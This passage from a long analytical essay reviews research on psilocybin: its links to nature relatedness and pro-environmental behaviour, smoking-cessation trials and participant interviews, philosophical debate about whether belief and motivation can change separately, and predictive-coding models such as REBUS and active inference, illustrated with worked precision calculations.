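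The psilocybin trial at King's College London did not use the Nature Relatedness Scale. Its closest measure was the part of the Life Changes Inventory on social and planetary values. On that measure, the 25-milligram group had a small lead over placebo on day 8 that was no longer significant by day 85. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues report that the psilocybin group's average stayed about the same, at 0.24 and then 0.25, so the lead shrank because the placebo group's average rose from 0.07 to 0.12. The score combines concern for society with concern for the planet, so it would rise even if only one of them had.

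PsyPost's *Psilocybin appears to have a uniquely powerful relationship with nature relatedness* reports on a pooled analysis in which lifetime use of psilocybin was more reliably linked to nature relatedness than use of other psychedelics was. Gandy, who worked on the analysis, said it would take prospective, double-blind, placebo-controlled studies to find out whether psilocybin is the cause.

### What people do about it

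People can say they feel connected to nature without changing how they live. If they also gave up meat, donated money or walked in the woods more often, that would be better evidence that their values had changed.

In 2017 the psychologists Matthias Forstmann and Christina Sagioglou surveyed 1,487 users of Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents reported how often they had taken each of 30 substances, completed the full Nature Relatedness Scale, and rated how often they did 17 things for the environment, such as saving water, recycling and flying less. About 27 per cent had taken a classic psychedelic at least once.

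Forstmann and Sagioglou fitted a structural equation model, a more general form of path analysis, that controlled for other drug use, openness, conscientiousness and political conservatism. People whose psychedelic use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on the self statements and 0.26 higher on the experience statements. They scored 0.15 higher on the perspective statements, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Higher scores on the self statements were associated with more environmental behaviour (0.64). The overall association between psychedelic use and environmental behaviour was 0.23, and the indirect association through the self statements made up 0.18 of it.

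Psychedelic use appears to be linked most strongly to seeing nature as part of oneself and least strongly to concern about what people do to it. That would fit a change in self-image better than a joint change in outlook and concern. But scores on the self and perspective statements correlated at about 0.75, which makes it hard for a model to separate their links to psychedelic use.

The survey asked about everything at the same time, so it can't show that psychedelic use came before feeling connected to nature. Forstmann and Sagioglou argue against the reverse order by noting that cannabis and tobacco also come from plants, yet their use did not predict nature relatedness. This counts against the idea that nature lovers prefer natural drugs, but it doesn't rule out a social circle that encourages both psychedelic use and environmentally friendly habits. They also worry that some users may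 identify with an eco-friendly lifestyle and report what they would ideally do. They suggest letting participants donate part of their payment to an environmental cause, so that researchers could observe an actual choice.

Later work on behaviour still relies largely on people's own accounts. Paterniti, Bright and Gringart (2022), in *The relationship between psychedelic use, mystical experiences, and pro-environmental behaviors*, surveyed 240 people online who had already taken psychedelics. Kettner and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 150 users. All of them said they felt more connected to nature after psychedelics, which suggests that the survey attracted people who had such experiences to report. Two-thirds said their environmental concern had grown, more than half reported greener behaviour, and 16 per cent had changed to a career they considered better for the environment. *Transpersonal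 Ecodelia* quotes similar accounts, including one from a respondent who went "from a daily meat eater to a vegan" and stopped wanting a well-paid career, preferring one that would benefit the world.

A change of diet or job is at least specific, and a partner or employer could confirm it. Evidence from people who haven't taken drugs suggests caution about inferring such changes from a questionnaire. In a study described by Nisbet and Zelenski, 145 Canadian managers completed the six-statement scale, then reported twice a week for eight weeks how often they had been in nature over the previous three days. Their scores correlated at only 0.26 with time in nature. A rise of 0.14 standard deviations in the score would therefore predict a rise of about 0.04 standard deviations in time spent in nature, even if the whole correlation were causal. *Catalysing transformational change through compound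 nature connectedness interventions*, a review of ways to strengthen the bond with nature, says only that there may be a link from psychedelics through connectedness to behaviour. No controlled trial appears to have recorded diet, donations or time outdoors before and after a dose.

### Minds first or concern first

Seeing minds in other living things could lead people to care about them. The concern could also come first, since people readily see minds in things they are fond of. For example, a gardener who has nursed a sick tree for years may start to talk about what it wants.

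To find out whether mind perception or concern changes first, researchers would have to measure both on at least three dates. They could then test whether a rise in mind perception at two weeks predicts greater concern at three months among people who were equally concerned at two weeks, and run the same test in reverse. No published study seems to have done this. Nayak and colleagues measured mind perception on three dates but not concern for the plants and animals they asked about. Kettner and colleagues followed nature relatedness without measuring mind perception. *Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations* measured concern for animals in a survey of 2,822 American adults, with questions on solidarity with animals, the wish to help them and speciesism (giving animals less moral weight because of their species). Adding such questions to a study like Nayak's would be enough for a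 first test.

Research without drugs offers some support for the idea that mind perception comes first. Forstmann and Sagioglou cite a study in which people who saw nature in human terms reported more conservation behaviour, partly because they felt more empathy with it. They also cite an experiment in which people who took an animal's point of view became more concerned about the environment and acted on that concern more. But imagining an animal's life may stir sympathy directly, without changing whether people think the animal has a mind.

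Participants' accounts sometimes make clear which change came first. One respondent in *Transpersonal Ecodelia* described feeling the surrounding animals living through them, and had eaten no animal products since. In other reports, the order is unclear. *Can psychedelics make you a more moral person?* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research in which people who had had meaningful psychedelic experiences tended to say they now thought more kinds of beings deserved moral consideration. They may have come to believe that more beings can suffer, or begun to care about beings they already believed could suffer.

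Concern might also grow without any new belief. Kettner and colleagues use the social scientist Renee Lertzman's phrase "environmental melancholia" for being aware of the ecological threat but apathetic about it, and they suggest that psychedelics can counter this state by bringing people closer to nature. People in this state already know about the threat, so only their concern would need to change. Testing this would require measuring what people know about the environment as well as how they feel about it. Marijuana Moment's *People Who Use Psychedelics Are More Connected To Nature* describes a study by researchers at Innsbruck and Zurich in which psychedelic users were both more connected to nature and better informed about climate change. This doesn't show that they learned the facts first, because people who care about the climate have more reason to read about it.

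## Known facts that begin to matter

Many smokers already know that smoking is harmful, like people who know about the climate threat but feel apathetic. Smokers are easier to study, because breath and urine tests show whether they have quit. If psilocybin helps them quit without teaching them anything new about the harm, their motivation will have changed while their knowledge of the harm stayed the same. Separability allows for this, but its critics say it cannot happen in a human brain.

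### Fifteen smokers, then eighty-two

*Pilot Study of the 5-HT2AR Agonist Psilocybin in the Treatment of Tobacco* (Johnson, Garcia-Romeu and colleagues, 2014) describes the treatment at Johns Hopkins of 15 people who had smoked for an average of 31 years and had tried to quit about six times each. Over 15 weeks, they received counselling and two or three doses of psilocybin, the first on the day they planned to stop smoking. Six months later, 12 of the 15 had not smoked for at least a week. That number fell to ten at twelve months and nine at an average of thirty months (Noorani, Garcia-Romeu and colleagues, 2018, *Psychedelic therapy for smoking cessation*). Two of the nine had gone back to smoking and quit again, one of them after almost three years.

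These rates are high compared with the usual long-term success rate with medication and counselling, which OPB's *A dose of psilocybin helps smokers quit in new study* (2026) puts at 20 to 30 per cent per attempt. But the pilot had no comparison group, and people willing to attend months of unpaid appointments to stop smoking probably succeed more often than most.

In a later randomised trial, *Psilocybin or Nicotine Patch for Smoking Cessation*, Johnson, Naudé and colleagues (2026) assigned 42 smokers to a single dose of psilocybin and 40 to nicotine patches for eight to ten weeks. Both groups had the same 13-week course of counselling. The main outcome was prolonged abstinence, meaning no smoking from two weeks after the quit date. The researchers counted anyone who dropped out as still smoking.

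| Group | No smoking in the past week, at six months | Prolonged abstinence at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 15 smokers, two or three doses of psilocybin | 80% | 53.3% |
| Randomised trial: 42 smokers, one dose of psilocybin | 52.4% | 40.5% |
| Randomised trial: 40 smokers, nicotine patches | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The odds of prolonged abstinence were about six times as high with psilocybin as with the patch, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 23. Psilocybin treatment therefore probably worked better in this trial, but how much better is very uncertain.

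The drug may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Participants knew which treatment they were getting, and 65 per cent of them had taken a psychedelic before, compared with about 14 per cent of Americans, so many had probably hoped for psilocybin. The psilocybin group also spent far longer with the staff, a median of 29.6 hours against 16.8, mainly because of the dosing day and the debriefing after it. Disappointment could have lowered the patch group's quit rate. At 10 per cent, it was close to the 8 per cent that nicotine replacement usually achieves on its own, but this group also had thirteen weeks of counselling and might have been expected to do better. *Therapeutic effect of psilocybin in addiction*, a review of earlier studies, lists another smoking trial that uses niacin, a vitamin, as the placebo.

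The shared counselling helps with the question of separability because it covered the health harms and financial cost of smoking, and the reasons for and against quitting, in both groups. Extra facts about harm are therefore unlikely to explain why more people quit after psilocybin. However, the measures that Johnson and colleagues describe include no test of what participants knew or believed about the harm, and participants rated their craving and readiness to quit only at the start.

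The trial is also limited as a test because its participants already cared about their health. To take part, they had to want to quit and to have failed more than once, and they rated their readiness at 9.4 out of 10 on average. They were unlike smokers who know the risks and do not care. Psilocybin may have weakened a craving that competed with their concern for their health, without changing the concern itself.

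### What the smokers said

Noorani and colleagues interviewed 12 of the 15 pilot participants, on average 30 months after their first dose. Two of the three who declined had never quit and the third had relapsed within a year, so most of the interviews were with people who had succeeded.

Five of the twelve described recovering values that had faded over the years, such as the importance of health. One woman said, "I don't think I changed my values, just remembered more of them." Another asked herself whether she had learned anything new and answered "No!" She felt she was returning to an earlier part of her life, when she had probably been a better person. Six interviewees said smoking now seemed trivial compared with what they had experienced in the session.

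"Remembering" a value can mean recalling that you once held it or being motivated by it again. A lapsed Catholic may recall that she used to love the Mass without wanting to go back, or she may find that she misses it and go on Sunday. The smokers seem to have meant something closer to the second, since most of them did stop smoking. On that reading, a value they had held all along began to motivate them again, and they didn't need any new information about cigarettes.

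But the people interviewed also reported changes in their beliefs. Seven reported insights into why they smoked. Four had come to see anxiety and fear as part of the cause. One recalled childhood abuse during her sessions and believed it had caused her smoking, though the researchers don't know whether the memory was accurate. Two concluded that even one cigarette would commit them to smoking again. Three of the five people who spoke of rediscovered values were among these seven, including the woman who had "remembered" hers. The woman who said she had learned nothing new also said the session had strengthened her sense that everything is connected, and that smoking would make her a polluter.

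The one interviewee who never managed to quit had a complete mystical-type experience, came to see how anxiety fed his habit, and said that people shouldn't contaminate their bodies with cigarettes. Yet he was smoking regularly again within days of his first session. He seems to have gained much the same insights as the others, but they were not enough to make him quit. His case doesn't show that he had insight without concern, because he may have wanted to stop and been unable to.

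Some of the insights may have come from the counselling. *Psychedelic Identity Shift* (2022) compared the pilot's treatment manual with the participants' reports and found that the manual covered each kind of identity change that seemed to help people quit. Two interviewees recalled that, before they took any drug, it had helped to consider that being a smoker was not a fixed part of who they were. Participants who felt they were remembering an old truth may have been partly recalling a conversation from the month before.

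Other motives had little to do with health or identity. One man said he wouldn't smoke because it would hurt the guides' feelings. Some held out because participants had to go at least four days without a cigarette to qualify for their second dose. An abstinence figure doesn't show whether someone stopped smoking because she now cares more about her lungs or because she doesn't want to let the staff down.

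Interviews with people who were not trying to quit anything raise the same difficulty. Metastasio, Prevete and colleagues (2025), in *The phenomenology of psilocybin*, interviewed ten healthy adults about a meaningful experience with the drug, which most of them had had outside a clinic. All ten described lasting insights into their lives and values. A person who has such an insight may be noticing what she has cared about all along or starting to care about something new, and she may find the two hard to tell apart. In the smokers' interviews, one man said that being outdoors was now "much more important" to him, which sounds like a new priority, while others spoke of going back to old ones. But nobody had recorded what any of these people valued beforehand. People who took psilocybin in a placebo-controlled trial also reported changed values without scoring higher on empathy, so feeling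 that one has changed, or returned to oneself, is not enough to establish either.

### New knowledge of old facts

The philosopher Chris Letheby's account fits the smokers' reports well. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), he discusses the idea that psychedelics give people "new knowledge of old facts". On this view, people may learn little or nothing new from a session, but they come to appreciate things they already knew.

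The phrase comes from an older debate about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Some philosophers reply that she has only come to know an old fact in a new way. A smoker who can define emphysema and say how common it is could be in a similar position after she spends a weekend with an uncle who has to rest halfway up the stairs. She might say afterwards that she never really knew what the disease was, though her definition of it hasn't changed.

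Letheby's larger aim in *Naturalistic Entheogenics* (2022) is to answer what he calls the Comforting Delusion Objection. The objection assumes that the natural world is all there is, and that psychedelic therapy helps patients by persuading them otherwise. If both are true, doctors should hesitate to prescribe it, however much better patients feel. Letheby accepts the first assumption but rejects the second. Patients in trials sometimes describe a cosmic consciousness or a divine reality, but they more consistently describe psychological insight, strong emotion, acceptance, and a changed sense of who they are. He concludes that the therapy works mainly by disrupting and revising how patients represent themselves, and that they don't need to adopt non-physicalist beliefs to benefit.

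The pilot gives Letheby some support. At least three of the smokers who quit did not have a complete mystical-type experience, and the man who never quit did. But the systematic review *Psychedelics, Mystical Experience, and Therapeutic Efficacy* reports a correlation of about 0.55 between participants' mystical scores and their success in staying off cigarettes. Letheby himself stresses that, across studies, such experiences predict benefit better than dose does. The correlation doesn't show which part of the experience mattered, or whether anyone needed to believe in another reality. A better test would measure patients' views about reality before and after treatment, and compare the benefits between those whose views changed and those whose views did not.

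Even if Letheby is right, his account involves a change in belief as well as motivation, because a representation of oneself is at least partly a belief. One woman from the pilot jumped up at the end of her sessions and announced that she wasn't a smoker any more. Her statement expressed both a belief about who she was and a decision about what to do. It was premature as a description of decades of habit, but as a decision it could not yet be correct or incorrect, and she made it true by not smoking for about three years (she started again after her brother died). On Letheby's account, the benefits may therefore depend on beliefs about the self even if they don't depend on beliefs about the universe.

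Fink (2022), in *Psychedelics Favour Understanding Rather Than Knowledge*, doubts that these gains amount to knowledge. He separates discovering an idea from having grounds for it. A dream of a snake eating its own tail led a chemist to the ring structure of benzene, but the dream was no evidence for the structure. Psychedelics, like many other things, can bring new ideas to mind, but people have to check whether those ideas are true some other way. Fink thinks "understanding" better describes what people gain. In his reply, *Self and Knowledge in Psychedelic Therapy* (2022), Letheby is sympathetic to that proposal but criticises some of Fink's arguments that psychedelics cannot help to justify a belief.

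Fink's distinction matters for the smoker who remembers abuse or decides that anxiety explains her habit. She may be right, and the explanation may help her quit, but her certainty after the session is not evidence either way.

### Is appreciating a fact a way of knowing it?

Someone who thinks that knowing and caring are inseparable can accept everything the smokers said and still deny that the two were dissociated. They can reply that the smokers' knowledge did change, because vividly grasping a fact is a fuller way of knowing it than being able to recite it. The smokers already knew about lung disease before the session, but they knew it in a way that bore on their own lives only afterwards. On this view, knowing and caring changed together, so the case supports inseparability.

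The reply is plausible up to a point. Knowledge comes in degrees of depth, and a quiz about tobacco would miss much of what a nurse on a respiratory ward knows. But if the only sign that someone has grasped a fact vividly is that she now acts on it, then anyone who stays unmoved has by definition not grasped it, and no smoker could count as a dissociation between belief and value. Inseparability would then be true because of how its defenders use the word "know", and no result with psilocybin or anything else could be evidence for or against it.

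The reply needs a sign of vivid grasp that doesn't involve wanting to quit if it is to be a claim about the mind. Possible signs are that a person can describe a day with emphysema in more detail, can say which of her own habits it would end, or thinks of it more readily when unprompted. All of these could improve in someone who is content to keep smoking.

A skilled torturer knows very well what his victim's pain is like, but he cares about it in the wrong way, and the knowledge helps make him effective. So grasping a fact vividly doesn't seem to determine what a person will want, although it may strengthen a concern they already have. Similarly, three of the pilot participants said that without the intention to quit, the experience could have led them to go on smoking. One explained that it made most everyday concerns, including smoking, look trivial. If they are right, the same perspective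 could have led to either choice, and their earlier desire to stop decided which. They were only guessing, but the guess fits the idea that knowing and wanting contribute separately to a choice.

### Testing knowledge and motivation together

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring knowledge and motivation in the same smokers before and after they take psilocybin, and in a comparison group. The most important baseline would come after counselling and just before the dose, so that facts learned from the counsellors would not be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

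The knowledge tests would need several parts. A quiz could cover the harms of smoking, with questions hard enough that few participants get everything right at the start, so that scores have room to rise. Participants would also estimate their own chance of dying from a smoking-related disease, because a person may accept the statistics but think they don't apply to her. They would say why they think they smoke, since pilot participants reported most of their new beliefs on that subject. A description task like the one about emphysema could measure how vividly participants grasp the harms.

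Measuring motivation takes more than a rating of readiness, which was already close to the maximum in the randomised trial. Participants could also state how many cigarettes they would buy at different prices, or choose repeatedly between a cigarette and a small sum of money. Breath and urine tests would show whether they stopped smoking.

If people's quiz scores, risk estimates and explanations stayed level while the price they would pay for a cigarette fell sharply, their motivation would have changed without a change in the everyday knowledge that bears on it. A defender of inseparability could then cite only the description task, and would have little evidence left if that had stayed level too. A single result like that can outweigh many cases in which knowledge and motivation changed together. The trial would have to be large, though, because a study of 82 people could easily miss a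 modest change in knowledge. To support a claim of no change, the confidence interval would have to be narrow enough to rule out any difference that could plausibly explain the quitting.

The best participants for such a trial would be smokers who know the risks and don't want to quit. Recruiting them for a smoking study is awkward, since it would mean offering them a drug to change a desire they are content with. But trials of psilocybin for depression probably already include some smokers who never asked for help quitting. Researchers could give them the same tests before and after treatment to see whether any of them start to care about the risks.

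## How psychedelics might change beliefs and values at once

Several of the smokers who quit after psilocybin gained both new insights and renewed priorities. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that could change beliefs and values in one session. The best known is REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), one of three prominent models of how the drugs work. Of the 28 papers in the systematic review *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*, 24 were closest to REBUS. The count is slightly biased toward REBUS because the review focused on the default mode network, which matters more in REBUS than in the other two models.

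### Loosening a belief

REBUS builds on predictive coding, the theory that the brain combines predictions with input from the senses to form its picture of the world. Higher areas of the cortex send down predictions of what lower areas should register, and lower areas send back the difference, called the prediction error. A woman walking downstairs in the dark who expects one more step gets a jolt when her foot meets the floor early. The jolt is a prediction error, and it makes her revise her idea of where she is.

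How much an error changes the prediction depends on precision, the confidence given to a prior belief or to incoming evidence. In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance, so a firm guess has high precision and a vague one has low precision. If the uncertainty in both the prior and the evidence follows a bell curve, the best combined estimate is an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (prior × prior's precision + evidence × evidence's precision) ÷ (prior's precision + evidence's precision)

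Suppose the prior is 0 with a precision of 9, and the evidence is 10 with a precision of 1. The estimate is (0 × 9 + 10 × 1) ÷ 10, which is 1, close to the prior. If the prior's precision drops to 1, the same evidence gives (0 × 1 + 10 × 1) ÷ 2, which is 5. The 0 could stand for a man's belief that his sister dislikes him, and the 10 for his memory of the night she drove five hours to help him. The same memory changes his mind more when he is less sure that she dislikes him.

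Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019), in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, propose that psychedelics lower the precision of prior beliefs in this way:

1. The drug activates serotonin 2A receptors, which are densest in the cortex, especially in the high-level areas that combine information from many sources.
2. It acts mainly on deep pyramidal cells, the nerve cells that researchers think carry the predictions. The drug makes them more sensitive and reduces the precision of the predictions.
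3. Prediction errors that strong priors would normally suppress reach higher levels and can change beliefs there.
4. As the drug wears off, beliefs become firm again, possibly in a revised form.

Carhart-Harris and Friston compare this to annealing, in which a metalworker heats metal so that its structure can rearrange, then lets it cool. They expect low doses to affect mainly vision, and higher doses to loosen the most general beliefs, such as a person's beliefs about their own character and views. This state can feel like an opening of the mind, but it can also be frightening, because small disturbances can then have large effects.

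The fourth step determines whether a change lasts. In the example, the revised estimate of 5 is tentative because its precision is only 2. If it becomes the new prior and its precision rises back to 9, ordinary evidence pointing to 0 with a precision of 1 will move it only to 4.5. But if the old prior returns when the drug wears off, the man will be back to his old belief the next morning. Carhart-Harris and Friston write that lasting revision can happen with the right intention, care and surroundings.

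In REBUS, "belief" includes expectations that nobody could put into words, such as those the visual system uses to find the edge of a table. "Evidence" includes memories and emotions as well as sensory input, and these may mislead. Lowering the precision of a prior gives more weight to all incoming evidence, including false memories.

Some findings from brain research fit the model. *Pattern breaking*, a review, lists less predictable brain signals and weaker influence from higher brain areas on lower ones. But it also notes that brain signals become less predictable during dreaming, deep meditation and jazz improvisation. Improvising jazz doesn't normally change a musician's view of consciousness, so less predictable brain signals can't be enough to change someone's outlook.

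### Eleven volunteers

In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* (2025), Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues tested whether people on psilocybin become less sure of their own beliefs. Eleven healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic received 1 milligram of psilocybin, too little to feel, and 25 milligrams four weeks later, without being told the doses or the order. The design matches that of the study in which 28 healthy volunteers' authoritarianism scores did not change significantly, so the eleven may come from the same trial.

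The day before the first dose, each volunteer chose a negative and a positive belief about themselves, a negative belief about someone they disliked and a positive belief about someone they loved. They rated their certainty in each belief from 0 to 100 that day and at four later points. On dosing days, they gave their ratings about four and a half hours after the dose, when the effects had largely faded.

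| Belief about | Day before 1 mg | Day of 1 mg | Day before 25 mg | Day of 25 mg | Four weeks after 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, negative | 70 | 69 | 72 | 57 | 50 |
| Oneself, positive | 82 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 89 |
| A disliked person, negative | 85 | 75 | 78 | 69 | 79 |
| A loved person, positive | 97 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 93 |

On the day of the 25-milligram dose, confidence in negative self-beliefs was 15 points lower than the day before, but this fall was not significant. Four weeks later it was 23 points lower, a significant fall (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 38). By then, confidence in positive self-beliefs had also risen significantly, by about 5 points.

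The researchers also recorded the volunteers' brain waves and calculated their entropy, or unpredictability. Volunteers with higher entropy one hour after the 25-milligram dose tended to lose more confidence in the negative self-belief that day (a correlation of −0.84 in ten people) and by four weeks (−0.72). Entropy at two hours had a correlation of −0.65 with the fall at four weeks, in nine people. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was significant, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06. Volunteers who lost more confidence in their negative self-belief also tended to gain more in well-being, with a correlation of −0.87 at four weeks.

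These correlations are very high, and studies of eleven people tend to produce exaggerated ones, as Zeifman and colleagues warn. They also did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Even the inactive 1-milligram dose was followed by a significant fall, of 10 points, in confidence about the disliked person, which may be due to chance or to the volunteers' expecting to change. The abstract says that psilocybin's benefits came about through the loss of confidence. But the reported analyses are correlations, and people who responded strongly to the drug might have had higher entropy, shifted beliefs and better moods without any one of these causing the others.

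The timing also fits poorly with REBUS. Average confidence in negative self-beliefs was lower four weeks after the session than on the day, but if the drug loosens a belief that then becomes firm again, confidence should be lowest during the session. Zeifman and colleagues suggest that something after the session, such as reflecting on the belief, continued the change. The volunteers also had a follow-up meeting with their guides, and the researchers think the supportive setting probably helped make the changes positive.

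The study did not measure values. The belief "I'm a failure" combines a view of what someone has done with a standard for what they should have done, so a person could lose confidence in it by adopting a kinder standard or by remembering some successes.

### Goals as expectations

REBUS can be extended to values because the wider theory behind it also covers wanting. In that theory, the brain can reduce a mismatch between prediction and reality by changing the prediction, or the person can act to make the prediction come true. Researchers call the second option active inference.

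Under active inference, a goal is an expectation that resists correction. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) criticise this part of the theory in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, and illustrate it with a hungry rat pressing a lever for food. On this account, the rat presses because it expects not to be hungry. It could also end the mismatch between this expectation and its empty stomach by accepting that it is hungry. It acts instead because the expectation has such high precision that the evidence can't revise it.

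Researchers can calculate such expectations from each outcome's return, meaning how good it is for the agent. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* converts returns into probabilities, so that the agent expects the best outcomes most strongly. Each probability is usually proportional to e raised to the power of β times the return, and a higher β makes the probabilities differ more sharply. Suppose a hot meal has a return of 2 and a sandwich has a return of 1. With β at 1, the agent expects the meal with a probability of 73 per cent and the sandwich with 27 per cent. With β at 3, the probabilities are 95 and 5 per cent. With β at 0.2, they are 55 and 45 per cent, so the agent is almost indifferent between the two.

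If some of the high-level priors that a psychedelic loosens are goals, one process could change both what people believe and what they want. Consider a lawyer who expects to be a partner in her firm by forty. While that expectation is strong, the gap between it and her present job keeps her working late. If its precision drops, the expectation can change to fit her job instead. She comes to see herself as someone who won't be a partner, and she stops minding. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* distinguishes goals like hers, which depend on circumstances and can change, from goals tied to survival, such as being fed, which are probably hardwired. A psychedelic would probably loosen only the goals that can change.

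This mechanism should make people more accepting and less driven, because a goal that gives way to the evidence moves towards how things already are. The fall in concern with worldly achievement in the King's College London trial would fit. The smokers fit less well, because those who quit took on a goal that conflicted with how they had lived for decades. Lowering β wouldn't explain their change either. As β falls, the meal and the sandwich become almost equally attractive, but the meal always stays ahead. Loosening can weaken an old priority, but a new one can only overtake it if the returns change too, and the person would have to learn the new returns from something.

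### Where modellers put the preferences

Although active inference describes goals as beliefs, researchers who build working models with it usually store preferences and knowledge of the world separately. *Simulating Emotions* sets out the usual parameters:

| Parameter | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A | how likely each observation is in each state of the world |
| B | how one state leads to another, including after the agent acts |
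| C | which outcomes the agent prefers |
| D | which state the agent expects to start in |
| E | which courses of action the agent tends to take out of habit |

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* describes a simulated subject in the middle of a maze. One of two arms probably holds a reward, and the subject can visit a cue that indicates which. The subject's C parameter gives it a strong preference for the reward and a strong dislike of an arm without one. A researcher could reverse these preferences and change nothing else. The subject's beliefs about the maze and the cue would stay the same, but it would go to the other arm.

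Some of the smokers' changes could have been in E. A man who always smokes after coffee might lose that habit without any change in what he knows or how much he likes cigarettes. A quit rate would not show whether the smokers' preferences had also changed.

A modeller has to combine a simulated agent's knowledge with its preferences before the agent can choose an action. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes this as an extra problem for active inference, which has to merge a model of the world and a separate set of desired outcomes into one mathematical function. *Active Inference* (2026) goes further, arguing that the framework "explicitly preserves" the classical division between beliefs and desires. In this view, an agent that behaves oddly may have mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model of its surroundings.

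Modellers chose to separate these parameters, so the separation can't establish how the brain is organised. But it does show that someone can accept active inference without treating wanting as a kind of believing.

Yon and colleagues offer behavioural evidence that beliefs and desires are distinct. When someone reaches for a mug, a single state that serves as both belief and desire can't represent both that the hand is by their side and that they want it on the mug. The single-state theory deals with this by lowering the precision of sensory signals until the movement is complete. But when something unexpectedly disturbs a reach, people see the disturbance and correct for it before the movement ends. Yon and colleagues also note that some people with addictions feel compelled to take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy, and that some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong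 urges to do things they believe have no effect. They accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but they think the separation must exist somewhere.

Others defend a more unified account. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions, which they call "first priors". Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference from how a person's feelings are changing to how strongly particular actions attract that person.

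Krupnik's account implies that feelings and motivation should change together after a session. If Yon and colleagues are right, a psychedelic could still change beliefs and wants on the same day by acting on both, but a person whose beliefs changed a lot might want the same things as before. We can't distinguish these possibilities from existing studies, because few measured beliefs and values in the same people before and after the drug.

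### Suggestion and mood

Neither version explains why people's beliefs change in one direction rather than another. *Computational spirits* argues that if psychedelics mostly relax prior beliefs, as REBUS proposes, it is odd that people's visions follow local beliefs and expectations so closely. The review describes fieldwork at a shamanic centre in the Peruvian Amazon, where social surroundings seem to gradually shape how people come to perceive an ambiguous sight or sound as a spirit. Noorani and Alderson-Day (2020), in *Spotlight commentary*, welcomed REBUS but asked for more attention to context.

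Heightened suggestibility could fill this gap. Carhart-Harris and colleagues reported it with LSD in 2015, and Carhart-Harris and Friston include it among the effects that REBUS should explain. *Do psychedelics change beliefs?*, a review, argues that the drugs may change how much feelings and other people's suggestions influence a person's beliefs, but don't create new beliefs. The person's expectations of psychedelics could affect both the session and the longer-term changes.

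If suggestion is the main cause, beliefs and values should change together when the people around the volunteer convey both. Someone at a retreat who hears that the forest is alive and that we owe it our care may leave with a new belief and a new concern. Suggestion would fit both the ceremony survey, in which feeling in step with the group predicted the shift away from physicalism, and the amplifier view of political change. If the staff talked about the nature of consciousness but never about how to live, beliefs should shift while values stay the same. Researchers could test this by randomly varying what volunteers hear in preparation, with a placebo group for each version.

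Mood could also change beliefs and values together. In *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, Blaise (2026) argues that loosening beliefs can't by itself explain why psychedelic therapy usually helps, since a loosened belief could just as easily change for the worse. She thinks positive feeling during the session is also necessary for the benefit, but not sufficient.

Her argument is about therapy, but it suggests that after a joyful session, people might think better of themselves and the world, and also care more about what they enjoyed. After a miserable session, the opposite should happen. That prediction is too simple for beliefs about reality, since some of the people Argyri and colleagues interviewed changed their worldview after terrifying experiences. Mood might therefore affect whether people welcome a change more than whether they change.

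### Insight without evidence

People often leave a psychedelic session feeling that they have learned something. *Knowing and being known* quotes the psychologist William James's remark that mystical states seem "to those who experience them to be also states of knowledge". *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people can have this feeling about false claims.

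McGovern and colleagues start from drug-free experiments that use related words and anagrams to produce false insights. For example, someone who has just read a list of words about hospitals might see a jumble of letters, feel suddenly certain that it spells "doctor", and be wrong by one letter. They combine this with four effects of psychedelics: activation of the 2A receptor, altered precision, a stronger sense that an insight matters (which they link to dopamine) and changes in memory. A thought that arrives in this state may feel like a discovery because of the state, whatever its content.

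The feeling of insight could attach equally well to "plants are conscious" and "my family matters more to me than my work", so a volunteer would report changes in beliefs and values with the same conviction. But her conviction about her family wouldn't in itself make her come home earlier. So if false insight explains most of the reported changes, volunteers should report new values more often than they act on them. The mismatch between reported concern for others and empathy scores at King's College London gives this some support, though the empathy scores were self-reports too. A thought that begins as a false insight could still change someone's behaviour if she acts on it for long enough. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* calls such revelations a "double-edged sword", since they can bring relief or serious distress.

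### Strengthened beliefs

Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, argue that psychedelics can also strengthen beliefs. A 2023 Psychedelic Science conference abstract for the same work describes this effect as occurring across much of the dose range and the idea as largely compatible with REBUS. The model combining the two is called ALBUS ("altered beliefs under psychedelics"). Zeifman and colleagues accept that it could also explain their results.

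The precision formula shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Each row below uses a prior of 0 and evidence of 10.

| Case | Precision of prior | Precision of evidence | Estimate | Precision of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Loosened prior | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Strengthened prior | 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Strengthened evidence | 9 | 9 | 5 | 18 |

Loosening the prior and strengthening the evidence both move the estimate from 1 to 5, but a loosened prior leaves the person unsure of her new view, while strengthened evidence leaves her surer of it than she was of the old one. A questionnaire that covers only what she believes would miss this difference. The certainty that many people report after a vision fits strengthened evidence better, although REBUS could also explain it if beliefs become firm again as the drug wears off.

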